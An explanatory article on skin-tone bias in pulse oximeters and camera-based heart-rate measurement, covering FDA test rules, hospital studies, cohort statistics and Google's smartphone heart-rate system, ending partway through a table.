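The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical oximeters before manufacturers can sell them. Its 2013 guidance allowed a manufacturer to test a new model on ten volunteers, only two of them with dark skin. Draft guidance from January 2025 would raise the number to at least 150 and limit how much accuracy can differ between skin-tone groups. No comparable US rule covers heart rate on a fitness watch.

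### From a ratio to a percentage

An oximeter measures the pulse at two wavelengths, one red (660 nanometres) and one infrared (940 nanometres), as Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) explain in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, and slightly less infrared. When oxygen falls, the red pulse therefore grows relative to the infrared one. The software divides the pulsing part of each signal (AC) by its steady part (DC), then compares the two results:

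R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

A textbook approximation converts R into a reading:

oxygen saturation (%) ≈ 110 − 25 × R

If the red pulse is 0.6% of the steady red light and the infrared pulse is 1% of the steady infrared light, R is 0.6 and the oximeter shows 95%. If the red pulse grows to 0.8%, the reading drops to 90%.

Engineers fit an oximeter's calibration curve to measurements from volunteers whose oxygen they lower on purpose, because light scatters in a finger in ways that are hard to calculate from theory alone. In *Real-Time SpO2 Estimation from Chest Reflectance Photoplethysmography*, a study of a chest sensor, 12 healthy volunteers with a mean age of 29 wore nose clips and breathed through a mouthpiece while researchers gradually reduced the oxygen in the gas. In tests of this kind, researchers hold the oxygen steady at several levels and draw arterial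 blood at each one to measure the true saturation with a laboratory instrument. They may also warm the volunteers' hands to improve blood flow, according to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*. Warming gives the oximeter a stronger signal than it would get from a patient with cold fingers.

The volunteers used to fit the curve are a training cohort in the same sense as the people whose data train a heart-rate algorithm. Every later user's reading depends on how light passed through those volunteers' fingers.

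### Why pigment can shift the ratio

Melanin absorbs more red light than infrared, and *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* gives this as a possible reason that oximeters read too high on dark skin. This explanation is incomplete because pigment reduces the pulsing and steady parts of each signal by the same factor, as it does with a watch's green light, so R doesn't change.

The ratio does change if some light reaches the detector without passing through the finger's pigment and blood, for example by leaking around the edge of the clip. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 90% and 5,000 units of stray light reach the detector at each wavelength. Suppose also that dark skin halves the red light passing through the finger and reduces the infrared light by a tenth.

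| | Red: pulsing / steady | Infrared: pulsing / steady | R | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 800 / 105,000 | 1,000 / 105,000 | 0.80 | 90.0% |
| Dark skin | 400 / 55,000 | 900 / 95,000 | 0.77 | 90.8% |

The stray light makes up a larger share of the red signal on dark skin, which lowers R and raises the reading. The heartbeat is still visible in both signals at the same rate, so the pulse rate would be correct for both people.

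The light source may have a similar effect. A red LED emits a narrow band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs more at the shorter end of that band, so the light that gets through dark skin is slightly redder on average. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs this redder light less strongly, which again lowers R. Lasers emit a much narrower band, and *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports a pilot study of an oximeter that uses them. The study was designed around nine people with dark skin and nine with light skin, which is a small sample for a conclusion as strong as the one in the title. In *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin*, Abrams (2025) reports that scientists who run an oximeter-testing laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) say the causes of the bias are not fully understood.

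These mechanisms limit what a more diverse training cohort can achieve. If engineers fit the curve only to people with pale skin, the dark-skinned patient in the example gets a reading 0.8 points too high. If they fit it to equal numbers of people with pale and dark skin, readings are about 0.4 points too low on pale skin and 0.4 too high on dark skin. The gap between the two is still 0.8 points, and a single curve that uses only R cannot remove it. The device would need better optics or more information about the skin.

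### Missed low oxygen in hospital patients

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), by Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan, drew wide attention to the problem. The team used hospital records to find oximeter readings taken within ten minutes of an arterial blood test. One set of records came from patients receiving extra oxygen at the university's hospital in 2020, and the other from intensive-care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They counted how often the true saturation was below 88% when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%.

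| Records | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 tests (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 tests (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 tests (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 tests (6.2%) |

The oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. The FDA issued a warning about oximeter accuracy in February 2021, after the study appeared.

Later research supports the finding, though with a smaller ratio. Abrams describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 15 studies, with 207,464 patients, in which Black patients were 67% more likely than white patients to have low oxygen that an oximeter missed. But these studies mostly used existing records, which often didn't identify the oximeter, and they grouped patients by race instead of measuring pigment, which can give different results. In a hospital study presented in 2025, 21% of patients were listed as Black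 in their medical records, but only 14% had dark skin when measured with an instrument (American College of Cardiology, 2025).

Martin and colleagues avoided both weaknesses. They tested five known models, which England's health service had supplied to people with covid-19 to use at home, on 903 patients in 24 intensive-care units. Nurses and doctors put two of the oximeters on each patient's hand and noted the readings just before taking arterial blood. The team measured ITA on the back of the hand and recruited extra patients with darker skin.

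At the same true saturation, all five models read higher on dark skin (a typical ITA of −44°) than on light skin (46°), by an average of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points depending on the model. This difference had a large effect on how often the oximeters missed low oxygen. When true saturation was 92% or less, the five models read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. The health service advised patients at home to seek medical help at 94% or below, so someone with a higher reading might have stayed at home.

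A small shift can have this effect because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, and an oximeter's readings average 91.5% on light skin with a standard deviation of 2 points. The display rounds to whole numbers, so it shows more than 94% only when the unrounded value is at least 94.5%, which happens 6.7% of the time. If readings on dark skin average 1.5 points higher, it happens 22.7% of the time.

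Martin and colleagues also found fewer false alarms on dark skin. All five models tended to read too low when oxygen was high, so the upward shift made some of those readings more accurate. Their patients were critically ill, and poor blood flow to the fingers may have made the difference between skin tones larger than it would be at home. Even so, the study shows that a device's average error is a poor guide to how many patients it will misclassify.

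### What ten volunteers could show

In 2013 the FDA advised testing pulse oximeters on at least ten healthy adults. At least two of them, or 15% of the cohort if that was more, had to have "darkly pigmented" skin, according to Medical Brief. There was no standard way to decide who qualified. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024) assessed the skin of 34 volunteers by eye and with an instrument. People were often classed as dark on the visual scale but not by the instrument, so a laboratory could fill the two places with people whose skin was only moderately dark.

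The main measure of error was the accuracy root mean square (A_rms), which the FDA wanted to be no more than 3 percentage points:

A_rms = √(average of the squared errors)

Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight, but the result still combines everyone into one figure. Suppose that an oximeter has no average error for eight of ten volunteers and reads 4 points too high for the two with dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups. The average squared error is 2² = 4 for the eight and 4² + 2² = 20 for the two. Then

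A_rms = √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20) ≈ 2.7

The oximeter meets the limit despite an error that could hide dangerously low oxygen. More volunteers alone would not reveal the error. Even if people with dark skin made up a quarter of a much larger cohort, A_rms would rise only to about 2.8. The test also needs a limit on the difference between groups.

The 2017 international standard is looser, with a limit of 4 points, and also requires only ten people. Martin and colleagues write that it has no requirements related to skin tone, but the laser study's paper says that at least two of the ten must have dark skin. In any case, Martin and colleagues found no clear pattern in A_rms across skin tones, even for oximeters that missed low oxygen much more often on dark skin.

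### The 2025 draft

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft published on 7 January, changes both the cohort and the definition of success.

| | 2013 advice | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| People with dark skin | At least 2, or 15% if that is more | At least 25% in Monk shades 8–10 |
| Other skin tones | No fixed groups | At least 25% in shades 1–4 and at least 25% in shades 5–7 |
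| Measurement of skin | No standard method | Monk scale by eye and ITA by instrument |
| Overall error (A_rms) | Up to 3 points | Below 3 points, with statistical confidence |
| Difference between skin-tone groups | No limit | Average error must differ by less than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

At least half of the people in the darkest group must have an ITA of −50° or lower on the forehead, so a laboratory cannot fill the group with people at its lighter end. With 150 volunteers, the darkest group would have at least 38 people, 19 of whom would meet the ITA condition. Each group must also be at least 40% male and 40% female. The draft sets no quotas for age or BMI, though manufacturers should report both.

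Manufacturers should apply the limits on group differences twice, first to the three Monk groups and then to ITA measured where the sensor's light enters the skin. For ITA, the limits apply to the expected difference between two people whose ITAs are 100° apart.

Two less prominent rules address problems seen in the watch studies. The test must exclude anyone whose data the manufacturer used to fit the calibration curve. The analysis should also account for every volunteer and every attempted pair of measurements, including failed attempts, and report how many were incomplete. A rule like that would have put the armband's missing readings in the study by Mulholland and colleagues among the main results.

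The draft still relies on healthy volunteers. In the 2025 hospital study, where the mean age was 62, oximeters performed worse than current regulatory standards allow, according to the American College of Cardiology. A laboratory cohort can have an ideal mix of skin tones and still differ from patients in age, illness and blood flow.

Even a final version would only be advice, and manufacturers could depart from it with good reason. In July 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had not finalised the draft and had listed it as "under construction" for that financial year. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that by October the agency had made it a second-tier priority for the 2027 financial year, which means the FDA will publish it if it has the resources.

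Some manufacturers have already updated their oximeters. MedTech Dive reported that Philips had received clearance for a new clip with an A_rms of 1.6 points and an accuracy difference of less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin. Medtronic said that its updated system exceeds the draft's requirements. These are the companies' own figures, but they suggest that a limit of 1.5 points is technically achievable.

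### Thirty-four oximeters and four sets of criteria

A UCSF team tested how much the choice of criteria matters. In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), Hughes, Chen and colleagues lowered the oxygen of healthy volunteers and compared 34 oximeters with arterial blood tests. At least a quarter of each cohort had dark skin. The team began before the FDA published its draft, so they used the criteria that they expected from the FDA and from the next version of the international standard. With cohorts of 24 people, the results were:

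| Criteria | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|
| 2017 international standard (A_rms up to 4 points) | 28 of 34 |
| 2013 FDA advice (A_rms up to 3 points) | 22 of 34 |
| Anticipated international standard (A_rms and difference between skin tones) | 21 of 34 |
| Anticipated FDA criteria | 1 of 34 |

Although 33 of the 34 oximeters failed the anticipated FDA criteria, only 11 read significantly higher on dark skin than on light skin over the full range of oxygen levels. Of the 22 that met the 3-point limit on overall error, at least 11 showed no such bias. Only one oximeter passed the criteria, so at least ten of these failed despite having an acceptable overall error and no such bias.

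The size of the cohorts probably explains many of those failures. Under the 2025 draft, the observed difference between groups must be small enough for the whole 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. Suppose that an oximeter's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The formula used earlier to compare two groups then gives these approximate results for the 1.5-point limit:

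| Cohort | People in the lightest and darkest groups | Margin of uncertainty | Largest observed difference that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 and 6 | ±1.4 points | 0.1 points |
| 150 | 38 and 38 | ±0.5 points | 1.0 points |

Under these assumptions, an oximeter that worked equally well on all skin would pass at most about one time in six with 24 people, and almost always with 150. Hughes and colleagues did find that more oximeters passed when the cohorts were larger than 24. A strict criterion therefore rejects good devices when the cohort is small, while a loose one such as A_rms alone can accept bad devices.

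The bias also differs between oximeters, so a hospital cannot assume that a result for one brand applies to another. Leeb and colleagues found that nine of 11 cheap fingertip models did worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest, and Martin and colleagues found higher readings on dark skin with all five oximeters they tested. But *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combined nine studies of a single device and found only one significant difference between dark and light skin, of 0.28 points.

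### How the choice of volunteers changes who passes

Hughes and colleagues also ran a Monte Carlo simulation of participant selection, which repeatedly picks a cohort at random from the available volunteers and checks whether the device would have passed with those people. Eighteen of the 34 oximeters could pass or fail depending on the cohort.

Suppose a laboratory has 12 volunteers with dark skin and needs six of them for a test. An oximeter reads 5 points too high for three of the volunteers and 0.5 points too high for the other nine. In this simplified example, the device passes if its average error for the six is below 1.5 points.

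| People with the large error among the six | Average error | Result | Share of possible cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 points | Pass | 9% |
| 1 | 1.25 points | Pass | 41% |
| 2 | 2.0 points | Fail | 41% |
| 3 | 2.75 points | Fail | 9% |

The same oximeter passes with exactly half of the possible cohorts. An honest manufacturer could get either result by luck, and one that repeated the test after a failure would have a 75% chance of passing within two attempts. A manufacturer that knew which volunteers gave poor readings could leave them out and pass every time. To prevent this, the FDA's draft asks laboratories to take volunteers consecutively from the available pool.

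The same luck of the draw affects the watch studies, most of which had only a few people with dark skin.

### The dispute over 150 volunteers

The statistical case for larger cohorts applies here as it does to the Duke study, and it is stronger when a group can have as few as two people. Abrams, who reviewed the draft for the consumer group Public Citizen, supports the larger numbers and stricter limits because they encourage manufacturers to develop more accurate devices. He also wants each label to give the measured difference between people with very light and very dark skin, and the number of people tested. The draft would let manufacturers state only that an oximeter performs comparably across skin tones.

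Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that two trade groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, called the number arbitrary. The manufacturers' association said that the FDA had based it on data from an oximeter of borderline quality. Both groups warned that testing laboratories lack the capacity for such large studies, which could lead to shortages, particularly of oximeters for newborns. They want the FDA to follow the next international standard, which would require 24 volunteers. According to the laser study's paper, at least six of those must come from the three darkest Monk shades and six from the lightest.

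The objection about the number is partly right. The number of people a test needs depends on how much a device's error varies between them. If the standard deviation in the earlier example were 0.6 points instead of 1.2, about ten people per group would give the same precision as 38. A fixed minimum of 150 is therefore more than the most consistent oximeters need. The draft acknowledges that the right number depends on the device and allows manufacturers to adjust a study's size as data come in, but it still recommends at least 150. For many devices, though, 24 people would be too few to demonstrate a difference of less than 1.5 points.

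The concern about capacity is harder to dismiss. The draft asks for at least 3,000 paired measurements, each of which requires arterial blood from a volunteer whose oxygen level a laboratory has deliberately lowered. The UCSF scientists and others have warned that the extra cost could make oximeters more expensive and less available. Abrams replies that price is a poor guide to accuracy. The UCSF laboratory had tested 33 models, priced from $10 to $5,999, and some of the cheaper ones did as well as more expensive ones. This shows that good sensors can be cheap to make, but a larger study could still be expensive.

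Martin and colleagues say the draft is too lenient. The largest difference they found between light and dark skin was about 1.5 points, and differences of that size or smaller greatly increased the number of missed cases. The draft is somewhat stricter than this comparison suggests, because a device with an observed difference of exactly 1.5 points would fail. But a device with a difference of 0.8 points could pass, and Martin and colleagues' results suggest that even this could matter to patients near a treatment threshold. Limiting the difference in missed cases would address the danger more directly, but it would require many measurements close to the threshold.

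### What applies to heart rate on a watch

The FDA's draft covers only oximeters intended for medical purposes. According to the agency's announcement, it excludes those sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which the FDA does not evaluate before they go on sale. A fitness watch that displays heart rate usually counts as a wellness product too. Because this classification depends largely on intended use, products with similar sensors can face very different requirements. AdvaMed argues that strict tests for home oximeters could lead manufacturers to sell them as wellness products instead, leaving buyers with less evidence than before.

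In January 2026, the FDA revised its general wellness policy. The new version allows low-risk products with non-invasive sensors to estimate even blood pressure or oxygen saturation without FDA review, if they are intended only for wellness and not for diagnosing or treating disease. It does not require manufacturers to test these products on a particular mix of people.

The medical draft has much weaker requirements for pulse rate than for oxygen. Manufacturers can check pulse-rate accuracy without volunteers, using an electronic simulator that imitates a finger's signal. To test performance with poor blood flow, they can set the simulated pulse to 0.3% of the steady signal. The limits on differences between skin-tone groups apply only to oxygen readings. This is partly reasonable, because pigment does not shift the timing of heartbeats. But a simulator cannot show whether a real device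 loses the pulse more often on dark skin, especially on a moving wrist.

The main American standard for consumer heart-rate monitors, ANSI/CTA-2065 (2018), is voluntary. It comes from a trade body, the Consumer Technology Association, and describes how to test monitors during physical activity. Researchers often cite its 10% limit for mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). Like A_rms, MAPE is a pooled average, so a watch can meet the limit while working badly for a minority of users.

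INTERLIVE, a network of six European universities and the manufacturer Huawei, has published more detailed advice for researchers. In *Recommendations for determining the validity of consumer wearable heart rate devices* (2021), Mühlen, Stang and colleagues call for tests in the laboratory and in everyday life, and ask researchers to report participants' characteristics, including skin type. The advice is not legally binding, and fewer than one in five of the validation studies that Schipper reviewed reported Fitzpatrick skin type. However, the developers of one phone-based heart-rate system designed their study around skin-tone groups similar to the FDA's.

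A heart-rate standard could use the draft's cohort, its instrument-based check on skin colour and its treatment of missing data, but it would need different limits. The draft compares the groups' average signed errors, which suits an oximeter that consistently reads too high but not a watch, whose high and low errors can cancel out. For heart rate, it would be more useful to limit how much groups differ in success rate and in the share of readings that are wrong by more than, say, 10 bpm.

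## Heart rate from a phone's camera: recruiting more people with dark skin

Measuring the pulse from video of a face is harder than measuring it at the wrist, because the camera depends on the light in the room and the face moves freely. Early tests suggested that the method failed badly on very dark skin. Google's researchers responded by recruiting an unusually large number of people with dark skin for a system that measures heart rate in the background while people use their phones. The system is more accurate on dark skin than earlier methods, but it gives readings less than half as often on dark skin as on light skin. Nobody has tested how much the recruitment contributed to the improvement in accuracy.

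### Two people with type VI skin

Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Type and Gender*, combined three datasets containing 417 videos of 73 people. The table shows their results for CHROM, a method that extracts the pulse by combining the camera's red, green and blue signals according to a fixed formula. (The numbers of people add up to 74 because of a small inconsistency in the original.)

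| Fitzpatrick type | People | Videos | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 12 | 3.4 bpm |
| II | 23 | 181 | 4.1 bpm |
| III | 22 | 148 | 4.2 bpm |
| IV | 20 | 58 | 2.1 bpm |
| V | 6 | 14 | 3.2 bpm |
| VI | 2 | 4 | 13.6 bpm |

The errors for skin types I to V average 3.4 bpm, a quarter of the error for type VI. But the type VI figure comes from four videos of two people, all from a dataset that recorded volunteers' emotional reactions, so one person whose face moved a lot could account for much of the error.

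CHROM has no training cohort, so a lack of dark-skinned people in training cannot explain its poor result. Nowara and colleagues also tested a neural network trained on 25 people with skin types I to IV. From type IV to type VI, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by about 6 dB for CHROM (from 1.4 to −4.3 dB) and about 15 dB for the network (from 4.6 to −10.4 dB). Most of the type IV videos came from the same dataset as the type VI videos, so unfamiliar cameras or lighting are unlikely to explain the network's larger drop. The results are consistent with optics causing part of the problem and the training cohort making it worse, but two people are too few to establish this.

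Evidence for the optical part has since become stronger. *Camera-Based Remote Physiology Sensing for Hundreds of Subjects Across Skin Tones* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested CHROM and five other untrained methods on videos of 893 people. Average error tended to rise from skin type I to type VI.

Sex made much less difference. In the 2020 analysis, CHROM's average error was 4.5 bpm for women and 3.8 bpm for men.

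Public datasets still contain few people with dark skin. Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025), in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, reviewed 100 studies and found that the most popular dataset, used in 26% of them, consisted mainly of white people. A more diverse dataset, BP4D+, appeared in fewer than 5%. They often had to estimate skin tone from ethnic labels, which is imprecise for the reasons given earlier.

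Researchers cannot recover this information later from the videos. *SAMA* (2026) reports an attempt to calculate ITA from face colour in five public datasets. Because the videos were underexposed, one dataset of light-skinned people had a median of −46°, which would normally indicate very dark skin.

### A finger on the lens

Google first tried recruiting equally across skin tones with a simpler measurement. For *Prospective validation of smartphone-based heart rate and respiratory rate measurement algorithms*, Bae, Borac and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers in Savannah, Georgia, to hold a fingertip over a phone's rear camera for 30 seconds. They used a colorimeter reading from the cheek to sort people into three skin-tone groups and recruited almost equal numbers for each.

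| Fitzpatrick types | People | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| I–III | 31 | 1.8% |
| IV–V | 32 | 1.3% |
| VI | 32 | 1.8% |

The differences were not statistically significant. This result is more informative than the Duke study's non-significant one because the groups were larger and the errors smaller. If we treat each reading as independent, as the team did, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the lightest and darkest groups runs only from about −1.2 to +1.2 points.

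However, the result provides little information about training cohorts. The algorithm mixed red and green in a fixed two-to-one ratio and picked out the strongest rhythm. Its developers chose that ratio by trying different weights and did not train a neural network. They used the balanced cohort to test the algorithm.

The measurement was also easier than filming a face, because the finger touched the lens, red light passes through melanin relatively well, and fingertip skin is usually paler than the cheek, where the team measured skin tone. Three of the four recordings were taken at rest, and the reference was a pulse oximeter, which also relies on PPG. The app succeeded on the first attempt 83.4% of the time and within three attempts 95.3% of the time.

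### Whom Google recruited for passive monitoring

Google's passive heart-rate monitoring system, PHRM, films users' faces with the front camera after they unlock the phone. The study, *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life*, was published in *Nature* in June 2026. Google's account of it, *Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera* (Teasley and Poh, 2026), gives more than 350,000 clips from nearly 700 people. The 2025 preprint gives 411,743 videos from 700 people, so its more detailed figures may differ slightly from those in *Nature*.

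The team divided participants into three skin-tone groups, much like those in the FDA's oximeter draft. In the laboratory studies, the darkest group had Fitzpatrick type VI skin, converted from colorimeter readings. In everyday use, where participants did not meet the researchers in person, the darkest group was those who matched their own skin to Monk shades 8 to 10.

Keeping type VI separate from type V makes a severe problem easier to see. If Nowara and colleagues had combined the 14 videos of type V and the four of type VI, the average error would have been

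(14 × 3.2 + 4 × 13.6) / 18 ≈ 5.5 bpm

That looks only moderately worse than the results for lighter skin. The preprint criticises the common practice of combining the two types.

Teasley and Poh write that people with dark skin made up at least 33% of the datasets. The preprint's figures match this for four of the five cohorts:

| Cohort | People | Share in the darkest group |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, training | 365 | 22% |
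| Everyday use, training | 82 | 38% |
| Everyday use, tuning | 48 | 38% |
| Laboratory, test | 104 | 34% |
| Everyday use, test | 101 | 37% |

The largest training cohort therefore had the smallest share of people with dark skin. Across the three cohorts used to develop the system, just over a quarter of people had dark skin, but they included about 130 people in the darkest group, compared with two in the 2020 analysis.

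For the everyday study, 231 people ran an app on their own phones for eight days and wore an ECG chest strap. The team put all of each participant's data into one set, for training, tuning or testing, and balanced the sets by age, sex, BMI and skin tone.

Age received less attention than skin tone in the everyday study, whose results provide little evidence about older people. According to the preprint, about 4% of the everyday test cohort were 60 or older, compared with 36% of the laboratory test cohort. Women made up 54% of the everyday cohort and 68% of the laboratory cohort.

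### From eight seconds of video to a heart rate

Each eight-second clip contains 120 frames. The software steadies and crops the face, shrinks each frame to 32 by 32 pixels and calculates how every pixel changes from one frame to the next. A neural network then converts these changes into a wave that resembles a PPG signal.

The software breaks the wave into its component frequencies and assigns a probability to each possible heart rate from 40 to 180 bpm. Its estimate is the average of those rates, weighted by their probabilities. The final reading is the average of the estimates from five versions of the network.

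The same probabilities provide a confidence score. If the network strongly favours one or two heart rates, confidence is high. If it spreads the probability over many, confidence is low. The team measured this spread with entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible heart rate, and Σ means adding up the results for all rates. An even split between 70 and 72 bpm gives a reading of 71 bpm and an entropy of 0.69. An even spread over 100 rates gives an entropy of 4.6. In the preprint, the system discards readings with an entropy above 3.17. If the team used natural logarithms, as in this formula, a reading at that cutoff is as uncertain as an even spread over about 24 rates.

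### Choosing the confidence cutoff

The team chose the cutoff using the 48 people in the tuning cohort, of whom 18 were in the darkest group. It had to meet two conditions:

- MAPE below 8% in each skin-tone group
- a difference of less than 3 percentage points between any two groups

These conditions prevent a good overall average from hiding a poor result in one group, but they don't limit how many readings the system can discard from each group. A cutoff could meet both conditions while rejecting nearly every clip from people with dark skin.

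The team then tested the system on 101 new people in everyday use. From the lightest group to the darkest, the MAPE was 5.04%, 5.12% and 7.84%. The highest error was just under the 8% limit used in tuning, and the largest gap, 2.80 points, was just under the 3-point limit. This is good evidence that the cutoff works for people outside the tuning cohort. It also means the groups' results are similar partly because of the cutoff. A less strict one would probably have produced more readings with larger errors.

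Teasley and Poh report that PHRM outperformed 15 leading published models on the same test participants. It was the only model with a MAPE below 10% in every skin-tone group, and 10% is the usual limit for consumer heart-rate monitors.

### Measurably worse, but "non-inferior"

The team tested fairness by checking for non-inferiority, which means that one group's result is not worse than another's by more than a margin fixed in advance. They compared each group with the other two combined and set the margin at 5 percentage points. A group passed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference was below 5 percentage points.

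In the preprint, the darkest group's MAPE was 2.75 points higher than that of the other two groups, with a confidence interval from 1.04 to 4.70. The interval excludes zero, so the system's lower accuracy for people with the darkest skin is unlikely to be due to chance. But the interval's upper end is below 5, the limit the team had chosen, so the system still counts as "non-inferior" for this group.

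The verdict depends on the margin:

| Margin | Upper end of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.70 | Pass |
| 4 points | 4.70 | Fail |
| 3 points | 4.70 | Fail |

At a heart rate of 70 bpm, the observed gap is about 1.9 bpm and the margin is 3.5 bpm. Neither difference would matter much to someone following a long-term trend. But the margin is generous relative to the average error in the two lighter groups, which was about 5.1%, so adding 5 percentage points would nearly double it. The preprint does not base the margin on any medical harm.

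The laboratory results differed more between skin-tone groups. In the preprint, the MAPE was 3.8% for the lightest group, 4.4% for the medium group and 8.9% for the darkest (confidence interval 5.6% to 12.6%). The darkest group's error was about 4.9 points above the average for the other two. With such a wide interval, it would almost certainly have failed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, but the preprint reports that test only for everyday use.

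The preprint still reports that the darkest group's overall laboratory error was significantly below 10%. This is possible despite the wide interval because the team used a test based on ranks, not averages. The group missed the target at rest, where its MAPE of 9.8% was not significantly below 10%, and under incandescent bulbs, where its MAPE was 11.1%.

### How gating turns unequal error into unequal availability

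All these error figures describe only the readings that the system kept. In everyday use, according to the preprint, it kept 58% of clips from the lightest group, 45% from the medium group and 25% from the darkest. Participants recorded an average of 231 clips a day. If that average applied to each group, a typical day would produce:

| Skin-tone group | Success rate | Valid readings a day | Clips needed per valid reading |
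|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 58% | 134 | 1.7 |
| Medium | 45% | 104 | 2.2 |
| Darkest | 25% | 58 | 4.0 |

Fifty-eight readings a day may be enough for a daily summary, but a person who wants to know how their heart responded to a stressful meeting is much more likely to find a gap in the readings.

Gating can turn a difference in error between groups into a difference in how often each group gets a reading. Suppose clear clips have an error of 4% and poor clips have an error of 20%. Suppose also that 60% of clips from light-skinned people and 25% of clips from dark-skinned people are clear, and that the confidence score identifies the poor ones perfectly.

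| | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE without gating | 10.4% | 16.0% | 5.6 points |
| MAPE with gating | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Success rate with gating | 60% | 25% | 35 points |

Gating removes the difference in error without making the camera better at detecting the pulse in dark skin. That is reasonable if a wrong reading would do more harm than a missing one. But as with the armband in the study by Mulholland and colleagues, comparing only errors would miss the difference in how often readings are missing.

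Real confidence scores are less reliable than the one in this example. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that discarding uncertain predictions can widen differences in accuracy between groups. In some groups with low accuracy, the models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. PHRM guards against this effect by limiting the gap in error between groups to 3 points, but it doesn't limit the gap in availability.

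*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes part of the problem to under-representation, because models' estimates tend to be most uncertain for the groups least represented in their training data. Under-representation cannot be the whole explanation for PHRM, whose estimates were most uncertain for people with the darkest skin even though they made up more than a third of its everyday training cohort.

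The preprint suggests that physical activity, phone models or lighting may also have differed between the groups. These differences may contribute to the gap in everyday use, but it was just as clear in the laboratory, where the team controlled the lighting and success rates were 93%, 80% and 45%. In natural light, the system produced a reading from 95% of clips in the lightest group and 33% in the darkest.

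Missing readings also affect the overall average. The darkest group made up 37% of participants in everyday use but supplied only about 22% of the valid readings, assuming everyone recorded the same number of clips. The overall MAPE is 4.8% when each reading has equal weight and 6.1% when each person does. Google's summary uses the 6.1% figure, which represents people with many missing readings more fairly.

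### Resting heart rate in the darkest group

PHRM also estimates resting heart rate once a day. It takes a value near the bottom of that day's valid readings, applies a fixed correction and combines the result with earlier days' estimates. The estimate requires at least 20 valid readings. A person whose phone recorded 60 clips in a day would get about 35 valid readings at a success rate of 58%, but only 15 at 25%, too few for an estimate.

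Of the 101 people in the test, 90 had enough readings on at least one day. For those 90, the system produced an estimate on 73.6% of days. The average error was 4.39 bpm, below the target of 5 bpm.

In the preprint, the average error per person was 3.7 bpm in the lightest group, 3.6 in the medium group and 5.9 in the darkest (confidence interval 4.2 to 7.5), so the darkest group missed the target. Its error fell as the system collected more days of data and was significantly below 5 bpm from the third day. Teasley and Poh conclude that PHRM matches wearables across all skin tones, but for the darkest group this is true only after the first two days.

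The reference was the resting heart rate from a Fitbit Charge 6, a Google watch that also uses PPG. If dark skin affected the watch and the phone in the same way, the error might not show up in the comparison.

### Did recruitment cause the improvement?

The preprint says that recruiting more people with the darkest skin let the team train models less susceptible to bias. It contrasts the 13.6 bpm error for type VI skin in the 2020 analysis with PHRM's 5.8 bpm error for the darkest group in everyday use.

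Those figures are not directly comparable. The older one comes from a fixed formula applied to four videos, without filtering out low-confidence readings. PHRM uses a trained network and discards three quarters of the darkest group's clips. The comparison with 15 other models is fairer because all of them analysed the same test videos, but they differed from PHRM in design as well as in training data. Teasley and Poh also say they devoted more training to the most difficult cases, which could have helped even with a less diverse cohort.

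Engineers usually separate such causes with ablation experiments, in which they change one part of a system and keep the rest the same. The PHRM team ran many. When they stopped calculating the changes between frames, one measure of error on the tuning data rose from 10.4 to 12.1 bpm. They also varied the image resolution, the size of the network and the number of networks they combined. None of the experiments in the preprint varied the make-up of the training cohort.

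The measure they used for these choices may even have been biased towards lighter skin. It left out the 20% of clips with the lowest confidence scores. If many of those came from people with dark skin, a change that improved the most difficult clips would have done little to improve the measured result.

To test the effect of diversity directly, researchers could train the same network on two cohorts with equal numbers of people and clips, but with different shares of participants in the darkest group, for example 3% and a third. They would then compare both versions on the same new people, either before gating or with the same share of readings discarded. Without such a test, the PHRM study shows that a system developed with a diverse cohort can achieve useful accuracy on dark skin, but not how much the diversity contributed.

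Tang and colleagues came closest to this test. They trained the same three networks on three sets of 23 people that differed in skin type, then tested them on three other datasets. On one of these, with only ten people, all three networks had their largest errors after training on types V and VI. The table shows how two of the networks, TS-CAN and PhysNet, did on the other two datasets, one with skin types III to VI and the other with types I to III.

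| Skin types in training | Darker test set, MAE (TS-CAN / PhysNet) | Lighter test set, MAE (TS-CAN / PhysNet) |
|---|---|---|
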